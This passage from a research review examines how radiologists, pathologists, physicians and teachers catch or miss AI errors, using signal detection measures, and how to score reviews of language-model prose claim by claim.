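The chest X-ray experiment confirms that private information is valuable. Clinical history made radiologists more accurate. Even among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without the AI gave higher estimates to patients who had the finding than to those who did not. But radiologists who had the history stayed practically the same distance from the AI's probabilities as radiologists who lacked it, and they should have stayed further away if private information were the reason for overriding.

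The other two studies support the same conclusion. Both groups of Danish physicians read the same patient descriptions, so neither had information the other lacked, yet physicians in the AI group changed their answers much less. In the ten datasets, if people had stood by their own answers for good private reasons, they should have shown better discernment than a second judge who had never seen the advice, but their d′ was no higher.

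These tests probably understate what an expert knows at work. A radiologist may have earlier images or call the referring doctor, but the chest X-ray experiment included only patients with no earlier X-rays. An override based on a specific fact the AI wasn't given is easier to justify than the general pattern of overrides in these studies.

Accountability should affect what a doctor does more than what she believes. If she fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer, she may order a scan when she thinks the chance of cancer is 10%, but that fear gives her no reason to think it is 30%. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for probabilities as well as decisions, and the AI had too little influence on the probabilities themselves. They also tested whether fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it, and found that radiologists did lower their estimates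 when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

Malpractice suits are practically absent in Denmark. When Huang and colleagues asked the AI group what they had considered when deciding whether to use the tool's result, nobody mentioned liability, yet a third of the group had ignored the tool. Automation neglect can therefore occur without fear of being sued. That fear could still add to neglect elsewhere, and neither experiment put a patient or a career at risk. It could also make experts more likely to act on AI output, as with the two radiologists in the Munich study who felt legally compelled to follow up whatever the AI had marked.

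The Danish physicians who ignored the tool were more likely to say they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. The two groups did not differ clearly in the quality of their antibiotic prescribing, so ignoring the tool was not a sign of greater or lesser skill.

A doctor who wrongly overrides an AI may never find out. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* notes that physicians often get no feedback on whether their diagnoses were right. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists did receive feedback while reading lung scans with AI. Over time, the radiologists rejected the AI's information less often, though they never stopped entirely.

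## What experience and skill change

A senior reviewer who catches more of an AI system's errors than a junior one may know the subject better and would have reached the right answer without the AI. She may also be better at keeping a correct judgment when the AI's output contradicts it. Either advantage would raise her discernment. But she may just reject more outputs of every kind, which would change only her response bias.

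Researchers mean different things by "expert". Most count years in the job or ask about specialty, and few test people on the task itself. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* applies the word to people who consider themselves knowledgeable, with or without qualifications. A doctor can have 20 years of practice and a high opinion of her own judgment but little experience of the disease in question.

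### Skill at the task itself

Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes*, measured how skill differs with training when no AI is involved. After 120 practice trials, undergraduates and pathologists at Vanderbilt University looked at images of single white blood cells and decided whether each was a blast cell, a type associated with acute leukaemia. Blast cells are the signal in this task. Pathologists counted as experienced if they had completed all four of their hospital's required rotations in blood pathology.

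| | Undergraduates | Less experienced pathologists | Experienced pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.45 | 2.22 | 2.73 |
| c | −0.07 | −0.41 | −0.16 |

Discernment rises with experience, but the threshold shows no steady trend. Trueblood and colleagues conclude that experience changes how well people tell the cells apart but not how readily they call one a blast cell. One group had only ten pathologists and the other eight, so they could have missed a modest difference in threshold.

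In one part of the experiment, a red dot appeared before half of the images to signal that the next cell was probably a blast cell. The participants knew that the dot was right 65% of the time, which makes it a crude version of an AI recommendation. A model that used response times as well as answers found a small bias towards "blast cell" in both groups before they saw the image, although the researchers had thought that novices might rely on the dot while pathologists ignored it. Some bias is sensible, because the dot carried information. A signal detection analysis alone showed only a marginal shift among the novices and none among the pathologists, so the evidence that the dot influenced the pathologists is weak.

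Skill may not come only from training. People who were better at recognizing unfamiliar, computer-generated objects also tended to have a higher d′ for the cells, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.35. Two reviewers with the same career may therefore differ in skill because one is better at recognizing objects in general.

In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who knew more about the task likewise had a higher d′, but their threshold was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices to the lower thresholds that came with AI recommendations.

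That conclusion goes further than their result, which was that knowledge did not predict the threshold. To show equal susceptibility, they would have to compare how far a recommendation moved the thresholds of people with more and less knowledge. The "experts" were also members of the public who knew more about word puzzles, and their d′ measures how well they spotted a theme, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

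Skill at a task helps a reviewer spot mistakes, even if she has no special talent for handling AI. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and she rejects any output that differs from the answer she reached herself. If she is right 70% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, she catches 70% of errors and needlessly rejects 30% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of 1.0. If she is right 90% of the time, her d′ is 2.6. In practice, d′ will be lower because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. A higher d′ among experts therefore doesn't show that they resist the AI's influence better.

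### Catching the AI's errors

Three experiments let us compare the discernment of more and less experienced people. Participants in each had to choose between two answers, so their accuracy when the AI was wrong is their catch rate, and their error rate when the AI was right is their needless rejection rate.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. They judged each image first without AI help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

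*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 endoscopists, four of them classed as experts. They watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and looked for cancerous or precancerous changes. The counts here come from the endoscopists who judged the videos first without AI and then with it.

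In the third experiment, from *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, physicians and medical students used a CT scan to decide whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They received one right and one wrong recommendation from a supposed AI.

| | Catch rate (H) | Needless rejection rate (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rainey and colleagues** | | | | |
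| Student radiographers | 49% | 43% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qualified radiographers | 64% | 35% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| **Roser and colleagues** | | | | |
| Non-expert endoscopists | 37% | 19% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expert endoscopists | 33% | 19% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Jussupow and colleagues** | | | | |
| Medical students | 46% | 13% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Physicians with up to a year of clinical work | 65% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Experienced radiologists | 67% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

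The qualified radiographers were better than the students at discerning errors, with almost the same response bias. They were also more selective in changing their minds, which they reported doing 19% of the time after seeing the AI's diagnosis, compared with 33% for students. Yet correct advice raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, slightly more than the students' 13. Wrong advice lowered it by 4 points, compared with 10 for the students.

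This is what better discernment should look like, but the evidence is weak. Each participant saw only three examinations, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The changes in accuracy are also approximate, because participants judged single images at first and whole examinations at the end. 43% of participants took the test on a mobile phone, which may help explain why qualified radiographers were right only 57% of the time without AI.

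The expert endoscopists were no better than the non-experts at catching the AI's errors, and hardly better at the task itself. Without AI, the experts were right on 71% of the videos and the non-experts on 68%. With AI, the figures were 74% and 75%. The experts averaged 15 years in practice and 71 Barrett's cases a year, compared with 10 years and 60 cases for the non-experts. A department that chose its reviewers by these credentials would have gained almost nothing in accuracy, though its reviewers would have been more confident, as the experts were surer of their answers whether or not they performed better.

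Roser and colleagues suspect that the experts were averse to algorithms, because a larger share of their changes than of non-experts' changes went from right to wrong despite correct advice. The comparison rests on five decisions by experts and six by non-experts. In all eleven, the person abandoned a first answer that the AI had agreed with, which looks more like second thoughts about a difficult video than a refusal to listen to the AI. There is better evidence that experts neglected the advice in the cases they had first got wrong, where they adopted the AI's correct answer 28% of the time, compared with 38% for non-experts. But with four experts, this difference could also be due to chance.

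### Same number of rejections, less serious mistakes

Some wrong diagnoses do more harm than others. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without AI. The pathologists classified each slide as normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia (a more serious precancerous change) or invasive cancer.

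The pathologists disagreed with the AI on an average of 32% of the slides, and this rate did not differ significantly from one pathologist to another. Only about 30% of those disagreements corrected an AI error. So experience did not make any of them noticeably more likely to reject the AI's output, but their mistakes had different consequences.

With AI, the pathologists missed cancer in 35 of 312 readings, and in 19 of those the AI had missed it too. Two throat specialists who missed a cancer the AI had also missed still diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, one by accepting the AI's answer and the other by rejecting its milder one. Two less experienced colleagues accepted the AI's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, although it had marked these predictions as low-confidence. A patient diagnosed with high-grade dysplasia will probably receive closer attention than one whose tissue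 is reported as normal.

These 19 misses came from only six slides, and the same pathologist had recognized the cancer without AI in only five of the 19 cases. Both facts weaken the evidence that the software caused the misses. The AI's overall effect was positive, raising clinical sensitivity for invasive cancer from 83% to 89%. All the pathologists also corrected the AI on the three slides where it mislabeled high-grade dysplasia as cancer. As with the false marks in Munich, false alarms seem to have been easier to correct than missed cancers.

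### When experts differ in bias instead

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports results for dermatology professionals and for non-experts judging art. When the AI disagreed with their first judgment, the professionals switched less often than the non-experts, whether the AI was right or wrong. When their first judgment was right and the AI was wrong, the professionals kept it 85% of the time and the non-experts 67%. When their first judgment was wrong and the AI was right, the professionals switched 10% of the time and the non-experts 31%. The professionals' higher rate of keeping correct judgments therefore doesn't by itself show that they were better at recognizing bad advice.

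When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals rejected 85% of wrong advice and 90% of right advice, while the non-experts rejected 67% and 69%. Neither group's discernment was above zero, and the professionals were more biased toward rejection, with a c of about −1.2 against −0.5 for the non-experts. The professionals came close to blanket skepticism, at least when the AI contradicted them. The two groups did different tasks, so the gap may have nothing to do with expertise.

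Other studies measure only how far people move towards the AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, participants with less investment expertise moved further on every behavioral measure, even though the more expert participants rated the AI higher on moral trust. These results don't show whether the more expert participants were better at choosing when to move.

Experts' thresholds for reporting a finding can also shift when they use AI. *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* fitted signal detection models to the readings of 20 expert radiologists, who had assessed 1,163 cases for 127 types of finding with and without a commercial AI system from Harrison.ai. With the AI, they were better at distinguishing patients who had a finding from those who didn't. They also became more willing to report findings, and their false positive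 rate rose.

The signal in these models is disease, so the radiologists could have improved just by following an accurate system. The study had no junior readers, so it can't show whether the experts' thresholds moved less than a beginner's would have. But it does show that expertise doesn't keep a threshold fixed. The direction of the shift may depend on the software, since the three screening radiologists Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested became less ready to call a mammogram suspicious when they had AI.

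### How an expert notices a wrong suggestion

Accuracy scores don't show whether a reviewer missed a conflict with the AI or noticed it and deferred. Jussupow and colleagues recorded 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians as they talked through their diagnoses. The novices were medical students and physicians with at most a year of clinical work, and the experienced group were radiologists averaging about nine years.

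Participants saw a CT scan, a table of lung measurements that software had estimated from it, and the AI's one-line recommendation of "COPD" or "no COPD". The researchers told them the AI was right 90% of the time. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so anyone could spot a wrong recommendation by checking it against them.

A physician had to form her own view from that evidence to notice the conflict. Some novices started from the recommendation instead. One, whose patient was healthy, noted that the AI had diagnosed COPD and then went looking for it. She remarked that part of the lung looked relatively normal and that she saw much less damage than in the previous patient, but she still diagnosed a less acute case of COPD. The scan never seemed to contradict the AI because she had no diagnosis of her own to compare with it. None of the experienced radiologists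 worked this way. They recognized patterns in the scan and considered alternative diagnoses, so a wrong recommendation conflicted with what they already thought.

Novices often noticed the clash but still gave way to the AI. Of the 44 who received wrong advice in the main experiment, 36 had first formed a correct view, but only 24 gave the correct diagnosis. At least 12 therefore gave up a correct view, while at most eight went wrong because they had started with the same mistake as the AI.

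The physicians who deferred to the AI did so in different ways. Some only compared how much they trusted the AI with how much they trusted themselves. One of them had correctly recognized COPD, but she wondered how accurate she and the tool were, said she would normally ask an expert, and then accepted the tool's answer. Others looked at the scan again, but only for evidence that could justify the AI's answer. One had seen several signs of COPD but decided that the patient might have emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD, so that he could accept the AI's "no COPD" without calling the lungs healthy.

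Physicians usually did well when they used what Jussupow and colleagues call active consideration, retracing how they reached their own diagnosis and looking for what might have led the AI to a different one. One participant who did this deliberately assessed the data before considering the AI's recommendation. When it contradicted her, she went over the whole scan again. She found that the air pockets were less striking than in the previous patient, which favored the AI, but the tissue still did not look normal to her, and she correctly kept her diagnosis of COPD.

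The experienced radiologists re-examined the evidence more than novices did when the AI was wrong. But they were also more likely to dismiss a contradictory recommendation without checking it, even when it was right, and to settle on a compromise diagnosis that accommodated a wrong recommendation. Of the 12 radiologists, ten were right without AI, ten with correct advice, and eight with wrong advice. These results did not differ significantly from the novices'. The physicians with up to a year of clinical work had the highest d′ in the table above, but each participant saw only one right and one wrong recommendation, and the gap between these physicians and the radiologists could easily be due to chance.

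The recordings are better evidence of how people reason than of how often each pattern of reasoning occurs, because somebody who has to explain every step aloud may check more carefully than she would on a busy ward. Jussupow and colleagues also used the same recordings to identify the patterns and to describe their outcomes, so the link between active consideration and accuracy needs a separate test. Still, their account suggests that beginners may lack the knowledge to reach a diagnosis before the AI supplies one, and that experienced reviewers may fail to reconsider their own diagnosis when the AI disagrees.

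### Who gains from AI assistance

If experience affects how people handle advice, it should help predict who benefits from that advice. The largest test is a separate analysis of data from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. It covered 140 of the radiologists and 15 tasks, from detecting fractured ribs to deciding whether an X-ray was abnormal. Each radiologist's error was the gap between the probability she gave and the one in the answer key, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her gain from AI was her error without it minus her error with it.

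Radiologists differed in how much they gained from AI. After an adjustment for chance, average error fell by 0.47 points in the half that gained more and rose by 0.36 points in the other half. Average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects are modest but large enough to change how radiologists rank.

Having more than six years of experience, specializing in chest radiology, and having used AI tools before each failed to predict which half a radiologist would be in. Combining all three did no better. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the rest by 0.09.

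Skill without AI did not predict the gain either, although a simpler analysis of the same data would have suggested that it did. For example, a group of radiologists might all have a true average error of 10 points, with or without AI. On a test of 30 X-rays without AI, one gets difficult cases and has an error of 12, while another is lucky and has an error of 8. With AI, both can expect to return to 10. The first then seems to have improved by two points and the second to have worsened by two, so a researcher might report that AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones, when it had no effect on either.

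The false pattern appears because the same unlucky score counts twice, once as evidence of low skill and again as the starting point for the gain. Let U be a radiologist's true error without AI and e the part of her measured error that comes from luck. If AI helps everyone by the same amount, a graph of gain against measured error should be flat, but it will have a slope of

Var(e) / (Var(U) + Var(e))

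Luck explains part of the variation in scores. If it explains 30%, each extra point of error without AI will appear to add 0.3 points of gain.

Split sampling removes the problem by measuring skill on one set of cases and gain on another. In the example, the unlucky radiologist would still look weak on the first set, but her bad luck would not carry over to the second, where her expected gain is zero. For each X-ray, the researchers measured the radiologist's skill on her other X-rays. Some luck remains in this measure of skill and makes any real relationship look weaker than it is, so they corrected for that too.

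The data showed a slope of 0.31 and a highly significant link between weak performance and gain without split sampling, but the link was no longer significant with it. Skill could still have a modest effect on the gain. But the result casts doubt on other findings that weaker readers gain most, if the researchers used the same readings to identify the weak readers and to measure their progress.

Radiologists who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with AI, overall and on most of the tasks. An organisation choosing reviewers therefore has good reason to prefer those who do well without AI, even though it can't expect the AI to help them any more or less than it helps their colleagues.

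The AI's accuracy mattered far more than anything about the radiologist. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the answer key, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 17 points.

### Why experience protects in some studies and not in others

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in Cologne and Munich, where wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which AI improved the AUC most for the most junior readers. The analysis of 140 radiologists did not find this pattern.

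Much of the conflict comes from measuring different things. Average gain combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and right advice is usually much more common. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered students' accuracy more than twice as much as radiographers'. But if the AI had been right 90% of the time, and right and wrong advice had affected each group as they did in the experiment, the radiographers would have gained 12.8 points overall and the students 10.7. Reporting only the average would make the groups look nearly alike, although the students are much more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

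The studies also differ in the range of experience they covered. All 140 chest X-ray readers were radiologists, and the analysis divided them at six years of experience. The most easily misled group in Cologne had five months of experience in mammography, and the one in Munich had at most a year in neuroradiology. If experience protects readers mostly early on, as they learn to recognize common findings, a comparison of radiologists with four and 14 years of experience will show little difference.

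*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* supports this explanation. It compared radiology residents early in their training with more advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. On cancer cases, misleading AI output nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy but did not lower the advanced residents' accuracy. The advanced residents chose the right next step for the patient 88% of the time with correct output and 96% with misleading output, a difference that is probably due to chance. They also had more training overall, so the rotation may not fully explain the difference between the groups. But even without decades of practice, they resisted errors that misled the early-stage residents.

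Whether experience seems to protect people may also depend on the type of error a study uses. Experienced readers coped better with the false marks in Munich than with the missed cancers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

Most of the studies that find a benefit from experience are very small. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), AI raised the scores of mid-level radiologists by ten percentage points and those of senior radiologists by four, but the experiment had only six radiologists across three levels of seniority. If the mid-level radiologists happened to score below their usual level without AI, their gain would look larger than it was. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found only three that suggested vulnerability differed by role or experience.

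The strongest evidence is that training improves skill at the task and that this skill remains useful when people work with AI. Beginners who can't yet judge a case alone are probably especially easy to mislead. Beyond that early stage, neither seniority nor specialty reliably predicts that a reviewer will catch the AI's errors. The four expert endoscopists had longer careers and greater confidence, but they accepted two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers.

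## Reviewing written answers from language models

Most of the reviewers described so far judged a label, a probability or a mark on an image. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce prose, which can be partly wrong. A drafted letter to a patient might give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose, and fail to mention an allergy. Accepting the letter would pass on the wrong dose and rejecting it would discard a correct diagnosis, so in practice the doctor edits it.

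An edit to an AI draft is weak evidence that the reviewer noticed its errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 physicians did not adequately address the errors. So seven to nine physicians sent a typical wrong draft unedited, and at least four more edited it but left the error wholly or partly in place. A department that treated any edit as a sign of careful review would have wrongly counted those four as having caught the error.

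Omissions are even harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, points out that a reviewer can find an omission only by recognizing what is absent. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models and four medical AI tools questions that primary care doctors had put to specialists. Depending on the system, between 3% and 25% of the answers could have led to severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The paper notes that an incomplete answer that people trust looks the same as a complete one. A reviewer reading such an answer has the same problem as the radiologists whose software had left a cancer unmarked.

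Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound, because the scoring was strict and often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items concerned counseling and follow-up. Busy doctors also leave things out. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found six omissions, but when six physicians wrote notes on the same patients by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time. The audit also found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one did not.

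Discarding the answers would not have been safer in Wu and colleagues' cases. Doing nothing for the patient carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of them, more than following any of the systems tested did.

Clumsy sentences may reveal that a person wrote a letter carelessly, but a language model's wrong sentences can be as polished as its right ones. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Her team found that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would have spent writing the messages themselves. It seems plausible that assured language also makes people more likely to accept errors, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly. Fluency might hide the signs of an error, which would reduce discernment, or make readers more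 inclined to accept everything.

### Scoring claim by claim

The tester can score a written answer as a whole or claim by claim. To score by claim, she lists the claims in each answer, determines which are wrong, and records which ones the reviewer objects to. H is then the share of wrong claims the reviewer objects to, and F is the share of right claims the reviewer objects to.

The choice of unit can change the result completely. Suppose each answer makes n claims, and a flawed answer contains exactly one wrong claim. A reviewer objects to a share h of wrong claims and a share f of right ones, and she rejects an answer if she objects to anything in it. If her objections to different claims are independent, her rates for whole answers are

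H = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows a reviewer with an h of 60% and an f of 10% who checks answers of ten claims each.

| | Scored by claim | Scored by whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 60% | 85% |
| Needless rejection rate (F) | 10% | 65% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The reviewer has fair discernment and leans towards accepting when her judgments are scored by claim, but the same judgments make her look close to a blanket skeptic when they are scored by answer. The difference grows with longer answers, and with 30 claims per answer she would object to something in 96% of the flawless ones. A d′ for prose therefore means little unless the tester states whether it was scored by claim or by answer, and how long the answers were.

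The catch rate of 85% also overstates how well she finds errors. It includes 25 percentage points from answers in which she objected only to correct claims and missed the wrong one. If she sends such an answer back because of those objections, the error may remain after the rewrite.

Scores based on individual claims depend on what the tester counts as a claim. If the tester doubles the list by adding statements that nobody would dispute, such as the patient's age, the reviewer's needless rejection rate falls from 10% to about 5% and d′ rises from 1.5 to 1.9, although the reviewer is no better at finding errors. The tester should fix the list before anyone takes the test and include a correct claim only if a sensible reviewer might doubt it.

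Errors in prose tend to come in groups. If a model mistakes heart failure for pneumonia, it will probably also recommend the wrong drug and follow-up. A reviewer who corrects the diagnosis may fix all three at once, so counting them as one error is fairer. For the same reason, 200 claims from 20 answers provide less information than 200 claims from separate answers, and the confidence interval should be wider.

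As a compromise, reviewers can highlight a doubtful sentence or paragraph without having to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins. But a highlighted paragraph may contain four correct claims and one wrong one, so the tester still has to ask what the reviewer thought was wrong.

Marking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal omissions, so the tester also needs a list of what the answer should contain. Wu and colleagues drew up such lists for 100 cases, with 4,249 possible actions in total. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. An answer should include actions rated 7 or above and leave out those rated 3 or below, while the ones in between are uncertain. Software then matched the text of each answer to the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so a hospital might not have to do the matching by hand.

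To test a reviewer with such a list, one could delete an important action from an AI answer and see whether she restores it. Her needless rejections are harder to count because she could add any number of unnecessary things. A cleaner method is to show some reviewers the complete answer and others the incomplete one, and ask everyone whether anything important is missing. H is the share of incomplete answers that reviewers call incomplete, and F is the share of complete answers they call incomplete. This d′ should be kept separate from the one for false claims, since a reviewer may be good at spotting a wrong dose but bad at noticing that a necessary blood test was left out.

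### A trial with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether doctors trained in AI would catch a language model's errors. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in writing, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references.

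Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients. Three physicians then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
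|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six patients, so they dilute the effect of the wrong advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three patients with unaltered advice, it must have named the correct top diagnosis only about 62% of the time for the other three, a fall of 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

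Because the trial randomly assigned which physicians received the errors, it is good evidence that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. It is much weaker evidence about discernment, because a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the physician caught an error. A physician who ignored ChatGPT could diagnose the patient correctly without ever seeing the error, and another could name the right disease but still copy a false piece of evidence for it. Treating the 62% as a catch rate and the 9.5% of wrong diagnoses in the first group as a needless rejection rate would give a d′ of 1.6, but it would count both physicians as having caught the error.

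The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping physicians rather than errors harming them. The result shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, but because everyone had taken the course, it does not show whether they would have done worse without it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave physicians with AI training a prompt designed to reduce their reliance on wrong advice.

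### Planted errors in an AI's assessments

A study of teachers comes closer to measuring discernment, because the teachers rated each AI output separately. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a written reason for each score. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

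The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points away. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 outputs that were within a point of the answer key. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the errors and needlessly rejected 10% of the right outputs. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7.

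The full range of agreement ratings gives an AUC of 0.77. Assuming bell curves of equal spread, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, so the two methods give similar results. The experts had some discernment but leaned clearly towards accepting outputs. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also rejected 29% of the correct outputs.

The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% when the planted score was two points off to 41% at three points and 55% at four. If the needless rejection rate is 10% throughout, d′ rises from 0.7 to 1.1 to 1.4, so the same people in the same session show twice as much discernment for the largest errors as for the smallest. Even the smallest were probably easier to catch than average, because Dong and colleagues dropped planted errors that a viewer couldn't verify from the video or on which the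 experts didn't clearly agree.

In one of the videos, the narrator places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented on not knowing enough to judge it. The experts were experienced teachers, but not all of them were biologists. If the AI had made the same mistake, they would probably have accepted it too.

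Another weakness is that the researcher who wrote the answer key had consulted the AI's comments. The AUC for error detection was still 0.77 or 0.78 with keys based only on the experts' own first scores, so this is less of a concern for that result.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

The experts could partly tell right outputs from wrong ones, but they changed their own scores only slightly more often after a planted error (21%) than after a right output (17%). Treating a revision as a sign that an expert had spotted an error would give a d′ of about 0.1, compared with 1.1 from the experts' stated agreement. An organisation that logged only revisions would conclude that its experts could barely tell right outputs from wrong ones.

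Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their ratings. However, an expert whose own score was already right had no reason to change it when the AI's output contradicted it. The direction of the revisions is more informative than their number. After planted errors, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the answer key, or about 4% of all the scores the experts gave in those cases. After right outputs, nearly all the revisions were improvements. So the failure to act did little harm in this experiment, and its main drawback was that experts made limited use of good advice. The average distance between their scores and the answer key fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, and by less when the key left out the AI's comments.

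The experts had their own scores to rely on, so if one noticed an error and did nothing, it stayed out of her assessment. But when a doctor edits an AI-drafted letter, any error she suspects and doesn't correct goes to the patient, so the same failure to act on doubts would be much more dangerous.

When people write their own text with an AI's help, they lose its good suggestions if they do nothing. In a randomized study, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans, some of them with access to the language model GPT-5.4. Access improved the plans, but the physicians frequently left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them in the chat. If they had added every recommendation it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the model's. This resembles the automation neglect of the radiologists who gave an AI's probabilities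 too little weight. But the physicians may not have rejected the recommendations they left out. They may have thought them too obvious to write down, or not read that far.

Reviewers can also judge one part of a case correctly and then follow a wrong AI estimate on the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents read written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. They put each case in a BI-RADS category and then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later. When the estimate was wrong, they still chose the right category in 93 of 150 readings, but in 18 of those 93 (19%) they chose a next step that matched the wrong estimate.

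The residents evidently sensed when the AI's estimate might be wrong. Their median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 when its estimate was right and 2 when it was wrong. Yet the share of correct next steps still fell from 84% with right estimates to 67% with wrong ones. Among early-stage residents, whose confidence fell only from 4 to 3, the share fell from 77% to 45%.

The paper says the 19% "altered" their decisions to follow the AI, but the residents didn't answer before seeing its estimate, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. The residents chose the wrong next step in 16% of readings even when the estimate was right, so some of the 18 might have made the same mistake anyway.

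The paper also argues that decisions are more vulnerable to the AI than categories are, because residents rarely combined a wrong category with a right next step. It puts the figure at 4.3%, but its own totals contradict this. Residents chose the right next step in 101 of the 150 readings with wrong estimates. At most 75 of those can also have had the right category, so at least 26, or 17% of the readings, had a wrong category and a right next step. Residents therefore often got only the category right or only the next step right. This gives test designers a reason to score the diagnosis and the plan separately, because a reviewer who corrects the first may leave the second as the AI wrote it.

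### When the right answer is not on the list

Language models often offer several possible answers. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, studied how physicians use such lists. At a hospital in Chengdu, 28 physicians each read the admission records of five patients with rare blood diseases. They diagnosed each patient first on their own, again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

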